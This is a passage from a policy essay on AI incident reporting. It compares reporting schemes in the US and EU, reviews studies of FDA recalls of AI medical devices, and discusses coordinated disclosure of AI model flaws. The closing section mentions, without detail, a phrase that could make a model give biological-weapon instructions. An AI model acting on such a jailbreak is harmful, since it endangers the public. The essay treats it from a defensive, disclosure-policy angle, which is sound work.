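| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | None | The published entries | Not systematically |
| California | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An anonymous annual summary | Not required |
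| New York, from 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An anonymous annual summary | Not required |
| EU, high-risk systems | Producers | 2 to 15 days | No public report required by Article 73 | Yes, the authorities |

None of the existing schemes would warn the recipe company about the triage assistant's fault. An authority that received the EU report could in principle trace the base model and contact other producers, but Article 73 does not require it to.

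### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices provide a partial test of whether lighter review lets faults through, because the FDA publishes both its authorisations and manufacturers' recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. Manufacturers can often correct a recalled device with a software update, so it does not always leave the hospital.

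About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation, which is a test of how well a device works on patients or their data. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which often doesn't require such a test. The obvious explanation is that a clinical test would have exposed some of these faults before they affected patients.

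But there are other possible explanations. Many of the devices were new, and for those authorised in 2024 the study could only count early recalls. Publicly listed companies made just over half the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because they sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault. The study therefore shows an association between missing validation and recalls, but not how many recalls validation would have prevented.

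It also can't show whether the stricter PMA route would have worked better, because very few AI devices have taken it. Dubin and colleagues (2021) compared the two routes for devices of all kinds that reached the American market between 2008 and 2017. Manufacturers recalled about 11% of roughly 28,000 devices from the 510(k) route and 27% of 310 devices from the PMA route. Strict review probably didn't cause the higher recall rate, because PMA devices are more dangerous to begin with and doctors and officials watch them more closely.

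An institute that compared recall rates between tiers could make the same mistake and conclude that testing was useless. It would learn more by comparing similar products within a tier, such as triage assistants with and without a clinical test. Given the early recalls, the institute could also review each high-risk product, and a sample of the low-risk ones, a few months after delivery instead of waiting for complaints.

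### Publishing a flaw before its repair

Attackers can also use a database meant to warn consumers. Security researchers usually report a software fault to the maker first and allow time for a repair, often 90 days, before they publish the details. Marcus's database would need a similar rule, but one deadline would not suit every fault.

The fault with the word "not" is mainly an accident risk, since patients aren't trying to fool the assistant when they send long messages. A nurse who knows about the fault can read those messages herself, so the institute should warn every affected clinic immediately, even if the repair is months away. If a phrase makes a model give instructions for a biological weapon, the institute should give the details only to the developer and to others whose models may have the same weakness. Ordinary customers can do little to protect themselves, and publication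 would give the method to anybody who wanted it. Customers could receive a general warning if there was something useful they could do.

Secrecy also gives a producer less reason to hurry a repair, and customers may go on buying the faulty product. A fixed publication date puts pressure on the producer, but a fault in a language model may still have no reliable repair when the date arrives. The institute could then publish that the fault exists and how serious it is, but keep secret how to trigger it. It would also have to guard the private part of the database very securely, since a list of unrepaired faults in hundreds of products would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments.

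Open-weight models are the hardest case, because delaying a public announcement until a fix is ready protects only the users who will install it. The institute could privately warn the largest companies that run the model and give them time to add filters, but it may never reach most of the other users without a public announcement.
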